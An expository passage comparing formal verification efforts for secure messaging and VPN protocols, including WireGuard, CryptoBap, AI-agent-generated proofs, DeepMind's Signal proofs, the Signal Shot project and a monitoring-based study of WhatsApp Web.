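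Work on WireGuard, a popular protocol for virtual private networks, comes closer. In *Sound Verification of Security Protocols*, Arquint and colleagues (2023) proved properties of a protocol model and then showed that source code inherits them. They applied the method to what they call a substantial part of the official Go implementation, which is widely used. The proof covers only the source code, so the result depends on the Go compiler, and it applies to a key exchange rather than a long conversation that has to recover from thefts.

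CryptoBap, the framework in Nasrabadi's thesis, also goes down to machine code. It works in roughly the opposite direction from DeepMind's system:

1. It translates the machine code into a simpler intermediate language.
2. It executes that code with symbols in place of actual values, treats each call to a cryptographic function as a single step, and so extracts a model of what the program does.
3. It translates the model for existing protocol verifiers, ProVerif for the symbolic model and CryptoVerif for the computational one.

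Nobody has to write the protocol model by hand, so nobody has to prove that the program matches it. Instead, one has to trust the translations and the two verifiers, and no small kernel rechecks the verifiers' answers. CryptoBap also handles loops only if they have a bounded number of passes, and a Signal conversation has no such bound. Nasrabadi, Künnemann and Nemati reported case studies on TinySSH, a small server for remote logins, and on WireGuard in *CryptoBap* (2023). By then, researchers had connected machine code to both kinds of protocol proof.

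Anthropic, working with the formal methods company Theorem, used AI agents for proofs about compiled code before DeepMind did. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic's October proofs cover 123 libraries and run to 180 million lines, about 28 times the length of the Signal proofs. Smith describes the results as security properties of libraries, which differ from a guarantee about two parties and an attacker on the network between them.

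So the narrow version holds, but WireGuard comes close to being a counterexample. How close depends on how strictly one reads "unmodified" and how much of an implementation a proof has to cover. A safer claim, which none of this earlier work contradicts, is that the DeepMind proofs seem to be the first proofs checked by a small kernel to connect forward secrecy and post-compromise security, over a conversation of any length, to the compiled code of a widely used messaging library. Doing this in four weeks is still a considerable achievement.

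### Two other projects on Signal

The Beneficial AI Foundation's Signal Shot project also aims to produce Lean proofs about Signal, but it starts from the Rust source. The slides on its first stage list continuous key agreement (CKA) along with the handshake and the two ratchets. CKA is the part of a ratchet that supplies fresh secrets, considered separately from the chains that turn those secrets into message keys. A proof that uses only the general properties of CKA can apply to both elliptic-curve and post-quantum ratchets.

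The project plans to connect the models to the code by translating libsignal's Rust into Lean with Aeneas. Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* describes a similar pipeline, built for other cryptographic libraries with Aeneas and a similar tool called hax. Runtime Verification says that Signal Shot is funding a proof of "the Signal messaging stack" and that the company plans to take part. The company sells verification, so it has an interest in the approach, but its pipeline is evidence that translating Rust into Lean is workable for serious cryptographic code.

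The September 2026 study by Said, Morio and colleagues, which combines verified models with monitoring, assumes and proves less about the apps than DeepMind's theorems do.

| | What the researchers analyze | What connects it to the running app |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | One compiled program | The expectation that the app's build behaves the same way |
| Signal Shot (planned) | Rust source, translated into Lean | The translator, the Rust compiler and the app's own code |
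| Said and colleagues | Models of the protocols | Monitoring of the runs that someone observes |

A source-level proof isn't tied to one build, so Signal Shot could make the first line of the app theorem much easier to establish for anyone willing to trust the compiler. The app's storage and other components would still need their own proofs.

Monitoring can catch mistakes in those places. If an app went back to an old session record, for example, a monitor that follows the sessions could detect that the next message doesn't fit the model. But an attacker may be able to cause a run that never happens in ordinary use, and that the researchers therefore never observed. One advantage of the method for WhatsApp users is that Said and colleagues looked at WhatsApp Web itself, while DeepMind's proofs and the plans for Signal Shot both concern Signal's code.
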